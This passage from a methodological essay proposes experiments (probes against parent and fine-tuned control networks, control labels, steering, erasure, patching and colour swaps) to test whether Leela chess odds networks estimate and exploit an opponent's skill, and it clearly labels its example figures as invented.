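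notune has published the training data and the script that generates the games, so a researcher could check which opponents the games contain. The researcher could then fine-tune a second network on the same number of games against Maia networks of several strengths. If a probe fails on the first network and succeeds on the second, lack of variation among the first network's training opponents is a better explanation for the failure than a poor probe.

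According to notune, the network evaluates the queen-odds starting position as completely equal. This is a strong built-in assumption. A probe for ratings can't detect it because it never varies, but comparing the network with its parent would reveal it at once.

Contempt and search-contempt build an assumption about the opponent into the search, so a probe of the network can't detect them. Someone running an engine with contempt could enter each opponent's rating before the game. The engine would then play differently against a novice and an expert, and a probe would correctly find no estimate of the opponent's skill in the network. To find where such a difference comes from, a researcher can compare the move the network ranks first with the move the engine finally plays. If only the final move depends on who the opponent is, the information about the opponent came from the search settings.

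## Which networks and control labels should the result be compared with?

A network can contain knowledge that looks human without having learned anything from people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues) examined a DeepMind chess program that learned entirely from games against itself. The study trained linear probes on positions from 100,000 human games to predict concepts that people use, such as king safety and passed pawns. Many did well. By the tenth of the network's 20 layers, one probe accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in an older Stockfish version's evaluations. Another could often detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero needed these concepts to play good chess, and a probe of an odds network could also succeed because the network needs the concept to play well.

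Probing language models for personal traits raises a similar problem. Garg re-examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate, but a classifier that only counted short sequences of characters or words in the conversation was 92 to 98 percent accurate. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these traits, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence of what the chatbot had worked out.

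A probe's score on an odds network should be compared with probe scores on other networks and for other labels. The comparisons proposed here would all use the same positions, taken from the odds network's games, and would fit a separate probe to each network. McGrath and colleagues also kept the positions fixed when they compared AlphaZero at different stages of training, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

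### The parent and untrained copies

The most important comparison is with the odds network's parent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) notes that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions on the assumption of optimal play. The same is true of a parent trained by self-play, so its training doesn't reward estimating a person's skill. If a probe reads the opponent's rating as well from the parent as from the odds network, training against human-like opponents can't be the source of that information.

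Probing an untrained copy of the network, with the same design but random weights, shows how much a probe can get from the input and the design alone. This can be nearly as much as it gets from the trained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules, and the probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

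Untrained copies cost almost nothing to make, so a researcher can use many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the real network and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language network. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random copies at any layer.

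However, training may have added something even if probes of the trained and untrained networks score the same. The probes may reach that score in different ways, which control labels can help reveal.

### Fine-tuning against other opponents

Fine-tuning for odds games changes several things at once. The network trains on positions with a piece missing, plays opponents who make mistakes, learns which mistakes people make, and learns to predict human-like replies. To find out which of these matters, a researcher would fine-tune several copies of the same parent network, changing one part of the training at a time. The main odds network would train against an unlabelled mix of human-imitating opponents of different strengths.

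One copy of the network would train on the same odds positions against a strong engine. If a probe for human skill improves on this copy too, familiarity with odds positions is enough to explain the improvement. The copy would lose nearly every full game at queen odds against such an opponent, which would teach its value head very little. The games should therefore start from positions partway through the original odds games, including some where the side giving odds has already caught up.

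**An opponent with inhuman weaknesses.** Another copy of the network would train against an engine that usually chooses strong moves but sometimes plays a random legal move. The engine's average loss per move should match that of the human-imitating opponents. In an invented example, those opponents lose 0.6 pawns per move on average and a random move loses 4, so the engine should play randomly 15 percent of the time. The researcher would vary this percentage between games to match the range of human strength. This copy can learn that opponents differ in how often they make mistakes, but not which mistakes are typical of people.

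**Imitation without winning.** The odds network's policy head learns human-like moves on the human side's turn, and learning to predict those moves could be enough for the network to estimate skill. To test this, the researcher would train a copy on only the human side's moves from the same games, leaving out the results and the engine's moves. Maia-2 and Maia-3 also imitate humans, but they are less suitable for this comparison because they receive the players' ratings. The comparison is most informative on the engine's turn, where only the odds network has learned to choose moves that beat people.

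*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language networks on data where a property always had the same value, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway. The equivalent here is a copy of the network that trains only against Maia 1900. The public queen-odds network may already be such a network, if Maia 1900 was its only human-like training opponent.

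The study also needs a positive control, meaning a network in which the probe ought to succeed. The researcher would fine-tune one copy on a mix of opponents labelled by rating band, and train an extra output to predict the band. The band should be a target for this output and not an input, because a probe could just read an input back. If the probe fails on this copy too, its failure on the odds network is very weak evidence that the odds network doesn't encode the opponent's rating.

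A further copy could learn to play without the earlier positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a Leela network adapted this way, with about 109 million parameters and no loss of playing strength. This copy can't use the opponent's recent moves, so anything a probe reads from it must come from the current board. Probing it would reveal clues on the board that the researcher forgot to include in the baseline features.

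The researcher should also check that the fine-tuning worked, by testing whether each copy plays better than the parent against the kind of opponent it trained on. All these matches need the same search settings, because Joshi found that changing the search alone could more than triple the win rate at queen odds.

### Control labels and selectivity

A probe has parameters of its own and can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because these control labels are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels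 minus its accuracy on the control labels.

| Probe and network | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear probe, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained comparison network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the small neural network did no better than the linear probe on real labels but was much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. In the last two rows, probes of the untrained network and of ELMo's second layer were almost equally accurate, but the control labels suggest that the probe of the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

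Later work questioned what control labels measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from prompts was 74.5 percent accurate on random parts of speech, which would make it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the network's activations may also help with the random task, so the probe may not be solving it alone. Belinkov adds that control labels suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build them for larger units such as sentences.

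A chess position is a larger unit in this sense, and the obvious control, shuffling the opponents' ratings between games, has limited use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels by whole sequences, ten times for networks from three training runs. The control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent on a task where guessing is 50 percent accurate. No probe can predict a randomly assigned rating in a new game, so a score above chance would reveal a fault, such as the same game appearing in both the training and test data. But the score should be about the same for every network, so this control doesn't help compare them.

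A stricter version shuffles ratings only among similar positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffled labels only among states from the same point in a language model's written reasoning, because the labels depended partly on how far the reasoning had got. All 50 of its main probes still did better on the real labels. In the odds study, a researcher could shuffle ratings among positions with the same material and move number. A probe that relied only on material and the stage of the game would then do as well on the shuffled ratings as on the real ones.

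To compare networks, the study needs a meaningless label that a probe can still learn. The researcher could draw a random number for each of the 384 combinations of piece type and destination square, then average the numbers for the opponent's last four moves. This control label depends on the same moves as an estimate of the opponent's skill, but not on how good those moves were. If fine-tuning only makes recent moves easier to read, the probe should improve on this label as well. Some sets of numbers will correlate with skill by chance, so the researcher should average the results over about 20 sets.

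### The difference-in-differences score

For a label $y$ and a network $N$, let $G_N(y)$ be the gain in $R^2$ from adding the network's activations to the baseline features, as in the proposed protocol. The score compares how much the odds network improves on its parent for the two labels:

$$D = \left[G_{\text{odds}}(\text{strength}) - G_{\text{parent}}(\text{strength})\right] - \left[G_{\text{odds}}(\text{control}) - G_{\text{parent}}(\text{control})\right].$$

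The first bracket removes what the parent already contained. Subtracting the second removes any general change in how easily a probe can read recent moves.

The subtraction is fair only if the two labels are about equally hard to predict. In the earlier invented example, the activations could add at most 0.06 to the $R^2$ for strength. The control label follows exactly from the opponent's moves, so its $R^2$ could rise by almost 1. A small general improvement in readability would therefore raise the control label's $R^2$ far more than the $R^2$ for strength. The researcher can correct this by adding random noise to the control label until the moves account for only 6 percent of its variation.

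All the numbers in the table below are invented. The last column uses the same formula, with each fine-tuned copy in place of the odds network.

| Network | Gain, strength | Gain, control | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.012 | 0.020 | – |
| Odds network, mixed opponents | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Odds network, single opponent | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Strong opponent | 0.014 | 0.024 | −0.002 |
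| Opponent with random errors | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Human moves only | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| Positive control | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

For the main odds network, the calculation is (0.030 − 0.012) − (0.025 − 0.020) = 0.013, or about 22 percent of the available 0.06. Neither odds positions nor a single human-like opponent would explain this result, since both copies score close to zero. Learning how often opponents make mistakes could explain some of it. But the copy that only predicts human moves scores 0.011, almost as much as the odds network. If these invented results were real, the odds network would probably estimate skill mainly because it learned to predict human replies. There would be little sign that learning to win added anything.

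The score can't remove a clue that is specific to strength. If fine-tuning makes game length easier to read, and weak opponents lose sooner, $D$ will rise even though the network estimates nothing about the person. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept of interest. Collecting the probe's false positives, as that paper did, would help here. If the strong opponents that the probe mistakes for weak ones mostly appear in short games, the probe is probably reading game length. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends supplementing random labels with a second control, the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the two groups. For an odds engine, the raw-history baseline serves as this second control.

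### Practical limits

Existing odds networks can't provide these comparisons. At least one was still private in April 2025, and the bots' networks differ in more than their handicap. According to Kaufman, the networks for knight odds and two-knight odds came from different volunteers, and the queen-odds bot's December 2025 update replaced a network based on a parent called T3 with one based on the larger BT4. If a probe did better on one of these networks than another, the cause could be the handicap, the training opponents, the parent or the size.

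Researchers who probe the public queen-odds network still need its exact parent for comparison, because another Leela network would differ from it for reasons unrelated to odds games. Volunteers have also trained other odds networks, which the bots don't use because they were no better. If the volunteers released these with their parents and training details, researchers would have a few more networks to compare.

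To get the full set of networks, a researcher would have to do the fine-tuning. There are six fine-tuned networks, not counting the copy without move history, and three of them can share the games against mixed opponents, so the study needs four sets of games. At 100,000 games per set, the low end of what the volunteers used, that is 400,000 games. Starting from a smaller parent would take less compute, though the result might not hold for larger networks.

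One training run per condition isn't enough, because two runs with the same settings can produce different networks. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero twice and found that its chess concepts developed in much the same way both times. But those concepts matter in almost every game, and a faint estimate of the opponent could vary much more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three runs of the main odds network give $D$ values of 0.013, 0.002 and 0.009. The average is 0.008, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.022. Five runs with the same average and spread would exclude zero. Testing more positions wouldn't help, because that measures each run more precisely but doesn't show how much the runs differ.

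### Reading the pattern of results

A positive control can fail because of the label as well as the probe. Garg's re-examination includes a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe was 74 percent accurate when the labels were black, white and empty, below the 80 percent of a baseline that ignored how discs change colour. Accuracy reached 99 percent with a linear probe when the labels were instead the player's own discs, the opponent's discs and empty. Other ways of expressing the opponent's strength are therefore worth trying before giving up on a positive control.

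*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, because probes detect correlations. The readings in the table below therefore concern only what a network's activations contain.

| Pattern across networks and labels | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The positive control fails | The study can't detect an opponent estimate, so a failure on the odds network means little |
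| The odds network does no better than untrained copies on the strength label, and its selectivity is no higher | The probe relies on the input and the network's design |
| The odds network and its parent score the same, above untrained copies | Ordinary chess training explains the result |
| The odds network beats its parent equally on the strength and control labels | Fine-tuning made recent moves easier to read in general |
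| The copy trained against a strong opponent matches the odds network | Familiarity with odds positions explains the result |
| The copy trained against a single opponent matches the odds network | The information is a by-product of fine-tuning, since that copy had no reason to tell opponents apart |
| The copy trained against random errors matches the odds network | The network may estimate how often its opponent errs, but not specifically how people err |
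| The copy trained only on human moves matches the odds network | Predicting human replies is enough, and training to win adds nothing detectable |
| The positive control succeeds, $D$ is near zero, and the odds network is more optimistic than its parent whoever the opponent is | The network has a built-in assumption that opponents are weak |
| $D$ is positive across repeated runs and higher than for every copy except the positive control | The network has an opponent estimate that depends on training to beat varied, human-like opponents |

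## How can one show that the network uses what the probe reads?

A network uses an opponent estimate if changing that estimate, while keeping the position the same, changes the moves it chooses. No one appears to have tested an odds network this way. Researchers have tried some of the methods described here on other chess networks, and the rest are proposals.

| Test | Run on a chess network so far? |
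|---|---|
| Steering | Yes, on Leela networks, Maia-2 and a chess language model |
| Erasing a direction | Apparently not |
| Patching activations | Yes, on a Leela network, to study future moves |
| Swapping colours | Apparently not as an experiment |
| Changing only the opponent's rating | Apparently not |

### Information that does nothing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found information in the language network BERT that had little effect on its word predictions. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. When this information was removed from the activations, BERT still predicted 94 percent of words correctly. Earlier layers may already have used it. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property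 affected BERT's predictions.

Probes can also miss activations that affect the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but replacing the activations for the objects had no effect. Researchers studying an odds network should therefore intervene at every layer, including those where the probe does badly.

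In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz found that probes could read the opponent's coming reply from Leela's activations, but changing the activations on the square of that reply had no significant direct effect on Leela's move. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They suggest this is because the reply in their puzzles was usually obvious, or because hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Traps differ on both counts, since the good reply is hard to find and the trap fails if the opponent finds it.

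### How much a move exploits the opponent

To test whether an estimate affects exploitation, a researcher needs a measure of how much each move depends on a fallible opponent. For move $a$ in position $s$, let $V_{\text{human}}$ be the engine's expected score against a human-imitating opponent at a fixed low rating, and $V_{\text{strong}}$ its expected score against a strong engine. The exploitation value of the move is

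$$X(s,a) = V_{\text{human}}(s,a) - V_{\text{strong}}(s,a).$$

If weak opponents find the reply to the trap 60 percent of the time and a strong engine always finds it, the trap scores 0.42 against weak opponents and 0.10 against the engine. Its exploitation value is the difference, 0.32. The safe move scores 0.30 against both, so its exploitation value is 0.

The researcher can estimate both scores by playing out games after each move, always with the same unaltered engine on the odds side. With 400 games per score, the standard error is at most 0.025. The odds network's own value head can't replace these games, because it already contains the assumptions under test. The positions also need to be close enough that the strong engine doesn't win after every move, which rules out most positions where the odds side is still a full queen down.

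If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to each move, its average exploitation in a position is

$$E(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,X(s,a).$$

If a network uses an estimate of its opponent's skill, $E$ should be higher when that estimate is low. But $E$ can also rise because the network is playing worse, since weak opponents sometimes fail to punish an ordinary blunder. Suppose a third move is a blunder that scores 0.15 against the weak opponent and 0.02 against the strong one. The table below uses invented probabilities to compare two possible effects of an intervention.

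| Network | Safe move | Trap | Blunder | Score against weak | Score against strong | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.321 | 0.212 | 0.109 |
| Sets more traps | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.345 | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| Plays worse | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.276 | 0.128 | 0.148 |

$E$ rises in both cases, but the score against the weak opponent rises only when the network sets more traps, so the researcher should report both scores as well as $E$. If both scores fall or both rise, the intervention has changed the network's overall strength. Only a gain against the weak opponent together with a loss against the strong one points to exploitation.

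### Steering the estimate

One could steer the odds network by adding a vector to its activations to make the opponent seem weaker or stronger. The probe's weights could serve as this vector, but they may point partly towards features that don't affect the network's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features inside a language model by how much a probe relied on them and by how much they affected the model's true-or-false answers. Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the answers.

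A second candidate steering vector comes from the proposed identical-board pairs, in which two different histories lead to the same position. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the activations after the history that suggests a weaker player minus those after the other. The steering vector $v$ is the average of the $d_i$. Since both histories end on the same board, $v$ should contain little information about the position itself.

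Any sufficiently large change to the activations will alter some moves, so the experiment needs control vectors. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds:

- **Random directions** of the same length as $v$ control only for the size of the change.
- **Random directions among the eight along which activations vary most** also control for disturbing a part of the activations that the network uses heavily.
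- **Sign-flipped averages** use the same differences $d_i$ but reverse a random half or so of them before averaging. This keeps the data and the method and removes most of the link with skill. Some of that link can survive by chance, so the researcher should check how closely each control vector points in the direction of $v$.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a stricter control for language models. It scales each random vector so that it disturbs the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the random vectors had almost no effect on it. For an odds network, the equivalent of unrelated prompts could be positions where every reasonable move has about the same exploitation value.

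Steering has changed the play of chess networks such as Karvonen's language model, with its skill vector, and Maia-2, in *Playing Dumb*. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* is the most relevant case for an odds engine because it steered a Leela network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found that the network often has the winning move of a puzzle as its first choice in an intermediate layer, then switches to a safer move by the final layer. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Out of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. They chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, where it did far better than steering with 50 random vectors.

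Sandmann and colleagues got more sacrifices out of Leela without changing any estimate of the opponent, which makes a steering experiment on an odds network harder to interpret. If the opponent-skill vector $v$ overlaps with one for boldness, steering along $v$ would also produce more traps. The researcher should measure that overlap, remove the shared part from $v$ and repeat the test. Including quiet traps, which involve no sacrifice or attack, would also help, because boldness alone shouldn't make them more attractive.

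A single vector may also be too coarse. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computations of BT4 into thousands of features. BT4 is the Leela network behind the queen-odds bot's December 2025 update. They removed features one at a time and measured how much the probability of a given move changed. In one position, BT4 gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 percent, and they traced the low probability to features that gave too much weight to defending a pawn. Researchers could use the same method to look for features in the odds network that respond to the opponent's mistakes and affect the probability of traps.

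### Side effects

Steering rarely changes only the intended behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours in three language models affected the others. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. For example, steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of these effects, so even after removing the overlap with boldness, the researcher has to measure how steering affects other kinds of play.

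Strong steering is especially risky because it can reduce the network's general ability. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains this by supposing that training teaches later layers to handle only a limited region of possible activations, and that a small push stays near this region while a large one leaves it. When Karvonen pushed too hard, his language model produced illegal moves and random characters. Illegal moves can't reveal this damage in a Leela network, because its policy head rules them out. Ordinary puzzles without traps are a better check, since a network that has become weaker overall should solve fewer of them.

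Steering should keep the probe's output within the range it usually takes on real games. If that output mostly lies between −0.4 and 0.4, for example, steering should not push it past those bounds. Within them, the effect should grow steadily with steering strength and reverse when the vector is subtracted. If traps become more common whether the vector is added or subtracted, it is probably just disrupting the network.

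### Erasing the estimate

Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, removes information instead of changing it. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and continued until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

This procedure can remove far too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on BERT's representation of parts of speech. The original method removed 765 directions, and the accuracy of BERT's word predictions fell from 94 to 15 percent. Removing 765 random directions lowered it to 5 percent, so the first drop is not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Mean projection, a simpler method based on the average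 activations for each label, needed to remove only 45 directions. This lowered accuracy to 65 percent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94 percent.

For weak and strong opponents, mean projection needs just one direction. If $u$ is the difference between the average activations against weak and strong opponents, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{h}$ is the overall average, the new activations are

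$$h' = h - \left[(h-\bar{h})\cdot u\right]u.$$

Every position now has the same reading along $u$, and the two groups have the same average, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart. *LEACE* (2023) does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. It also offers an "oracle" version, which uses the true label $z$ of each position:

$$h' = h - \frac{\text{Cov}(h,z)}{\text{Var}(z)}\,(z-\bar{z}).$$

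The ordinary version is the right choice here, even though the researcher knows Maia-2's rating setting in every game and could use the oracle version. Four moves are weak evidence, so the network's estimate will often be far from the true rating. The oracle version removes only the part of the estimate that follows the true rating, leaving errors that the network could still act on, while the ordinary version removes those errors too.

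Erasure should have a different effect on an odds network than on BERT. Without an opponent estimate, the network would still have its built-in assumption that opponents are weak, so it might set just as many traps. But in the identical-board pairs, the probability of a trap should no longer depend on $\Lambda$, the evidence from the opponent's recent moves that the opponent is strong. Erasing a random direction, or the direction for the meaningless control label, should leave that dependence intact.

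*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges an erasure by its completeness (how fully it removes the target) and its selectivity (how little it changes anything else). There is a trade-off between the two, since doing nothing is perfectly selective but removes none of the target. Completeness is a particular concern in a Leela network because the activations still contain the opponent's recent moves, and later layers could estimate skill from them again. The researcher should fit new skill probes at every later layer and, where they succeed, erase the estimate there too. If the erasure is selective, probes for material and threats should still work as well as before.

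### Patching from one opponent to another

Activation patching runs a network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this complements erasure by testing whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Jenner and colleagues introduced the method to Leela networks in 2024. They took 22,500 puzzles that their network solved, made a small change to each board, and copied activations from the changed board one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the winning side's next move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of only 0.55. Cruz later extended the result to moves further ahead, and Sandmann and colleagues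 found the same pattern in puzzles that Leela fails to solve.

For an opponent estimate, the two runs should come from games against a weak and a strong player. If the boards differ, however, patching will carry over facts about the position as well, so the identical-board pairs are again the right material. Even then, copying a whole early layer would merely give the network the other history. The researcher should copy only the part along the estimate's direction:

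$$h' = h_{\text{weak}} + \left[(h_{\text{strong}}-h_{\text{weak}})\cdot u\right]u.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network chooses the trap with probability 40 percent after the weak history and 30 percent after the strong one. If patching lowers the 40 percent to 36 percent, the patch reproduces about 38 percent of the difference in log odds between the two histories. The rest would come from other effects of the history or from parts of the estimate that lie outside $u$. As a control, the researcher can patch between two histories with different moves that suggest the same skill, and this should change the trap's probability very little.

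The choice of pairs also matters. Jenner and colleagues kept only board changes that strongly affected their network but hardly affected a weaker Leela network, to focus on what the stronger one had learned. A study of an odds network could similarly keep pairs in which the history affects the odds network's moves but not its parent's. Because this selects for large effects, the researcher should choose the layer and direction on one set of pairs and measure the effect on a new set selected the same way.

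The network from Jenner and colleagues' study is unsuitable for this experiment, since it ignores earlier positions.

### Swapping the colours

The Leela odds networks learned to play the stronger side only as White, which allows a simple test of their built-in assumption. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes how Leela's input always shows the board from the point of view of the side to move and marks the actual colour separately. If a researcher swaps the colours and flips the board, the pieces look exactly the same to the network, and only the colour marker changes. (The test requires a network whose input has this marker. Lc0's need for the SwapColors option suggests that the odds networks do.)

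Let $v_W$ be the network's expected score for the side to move when the marker says White, and $v_B$ its expected score for the same side when the marker says Black. The built-in assumption is then

$$B = \left(v_W - v_B\right)_{\text{odds}} - \left(v_W - v_B\right)_{\text{parent}}.$$

The parent learned from games in which both colours were equally strong, so its two scores should be nearly equal. In an invented example, the odds network scores a level position 0.80 as White and 0.35 as Black, while the parent scores it 0.52 and 0.51, so $B$ is 0.44. Positions with level material are best for this test because Black never started with a piece missing in training, so an odds position with the colours swapped would be unlike the training positions.

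The swap reverses both sides at once, so some of $B$ reflects the strength of the side to move rather than the weakness of its opponent. Subtracting the $B$ of the proposed copy of the network that trains against a strong engine would leave the part that depends on a fallible opponent, because that copy's White side never faces human mistakes.

A large $B$ would provide a useful check on the other methods. Training strongly rewards the odds network for using colour, so erasing the direction for colour should reduce $B$. If it doesn't, finding no effect from erasing the direction for the opponent's skill would be only weak evidence that the network doesn't use that direction. A large $B$ would not itself be evidence of an opponent estimate, since the colour is the same for every opponent.

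### Changing only the opponent's rating

Maia-2 and Maia-3 take both players' ratings as input, so a researcher can change only the opponent's rating. This avoids the side effects of steering and requires no new training. Neither *Playing Dumb* nor Litman's study of Maia-3 separated the effects of the two ratings.

The proposed test holds the rating of the player to move at 1500 and varies the opponent's rating across Maia-2's 11 bands. It also keeps the exploitation values fixed, so any change in $E$ comes from the network's choice of moves. If people play more aggressively against weaker opponents, as Tang and colleagues suggest, $E$ should rise as the opponent's rating falls. Tang and colleagues are less sure about stronger opponents, who might make people either more or less cautious.

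The value head can show whether the network uses the opponent's rating at all. By the Elo formula, a 1500 player should score about 0.76 against a 1300 player and 0.24 against a 1700 player, so the value head's predictions in level positions should change by roughly that much. If they do but $E$ stays the same, the network uses the rating to predict results but not to choose moves. That could be because people don't set more traps for weaker opponents.

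A rise in $E$ would also need careful interpretation, because players who often face much stronger or weaker opponents may differ from other players with the same rating, and the network could have learned that difference. The predicted moves may also become better or worse overall, so both scores matter here too. Repeating the test in Maia-3 would show whether the result is specific to Maia-2.

Whatever the outcome, the test concerns a rating that the network receives, not one that it infers from the opponent's moves.

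### With and without search

Researchers should test each intervention first on the network alone, by looking at its move probabilities, and then in the full engine, because an effect can appear in one and not the other.

Search can remove an effect on the policy head, because the policy head's influence on a move shrinks as the move gets more visits. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela solves most of the puzzles its policy head gets wrong if it searches enough positions. Similarly, a steered policy head might favour a trap that the search then rejects. A small effect on the value head, however, could add up over thousands of positions and change the final move even when the move probabilities barely differ.

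The experimenter also has to choose where in the search to intervene. An odds network's own estimate should fade as the search looks further ahead, because the history then contains fewer moves that were actually played. Steering at every position would supply an estimate where the network could not have formed one, and would exaggerate how much the engine normally relies on such estimates. Steering only at the start of the search is closer to real play.

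The researcher should also compare steering on the engine's turns with steering on the opponent's turns. Steering on the opponent's turns may make the network predict more mistakes, and the search will then rate traps more highly by itself. This matters especially with search-contempt, which freezes the opponent's replies in proportions that depend on those predictions. The engine would then use the estimate only through the search, and the network's own choice of moves might not depend on it.

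Playing whole games is the most realistic test, but it is very insensitive. In the earlier example, seeing four of the opponent's moves was worth only 0.01 points per decision. If one such decision came up in each game, detecting the loss of that advantage would take about 20,000 games with the estimate erased and another 20,000 with it intact.
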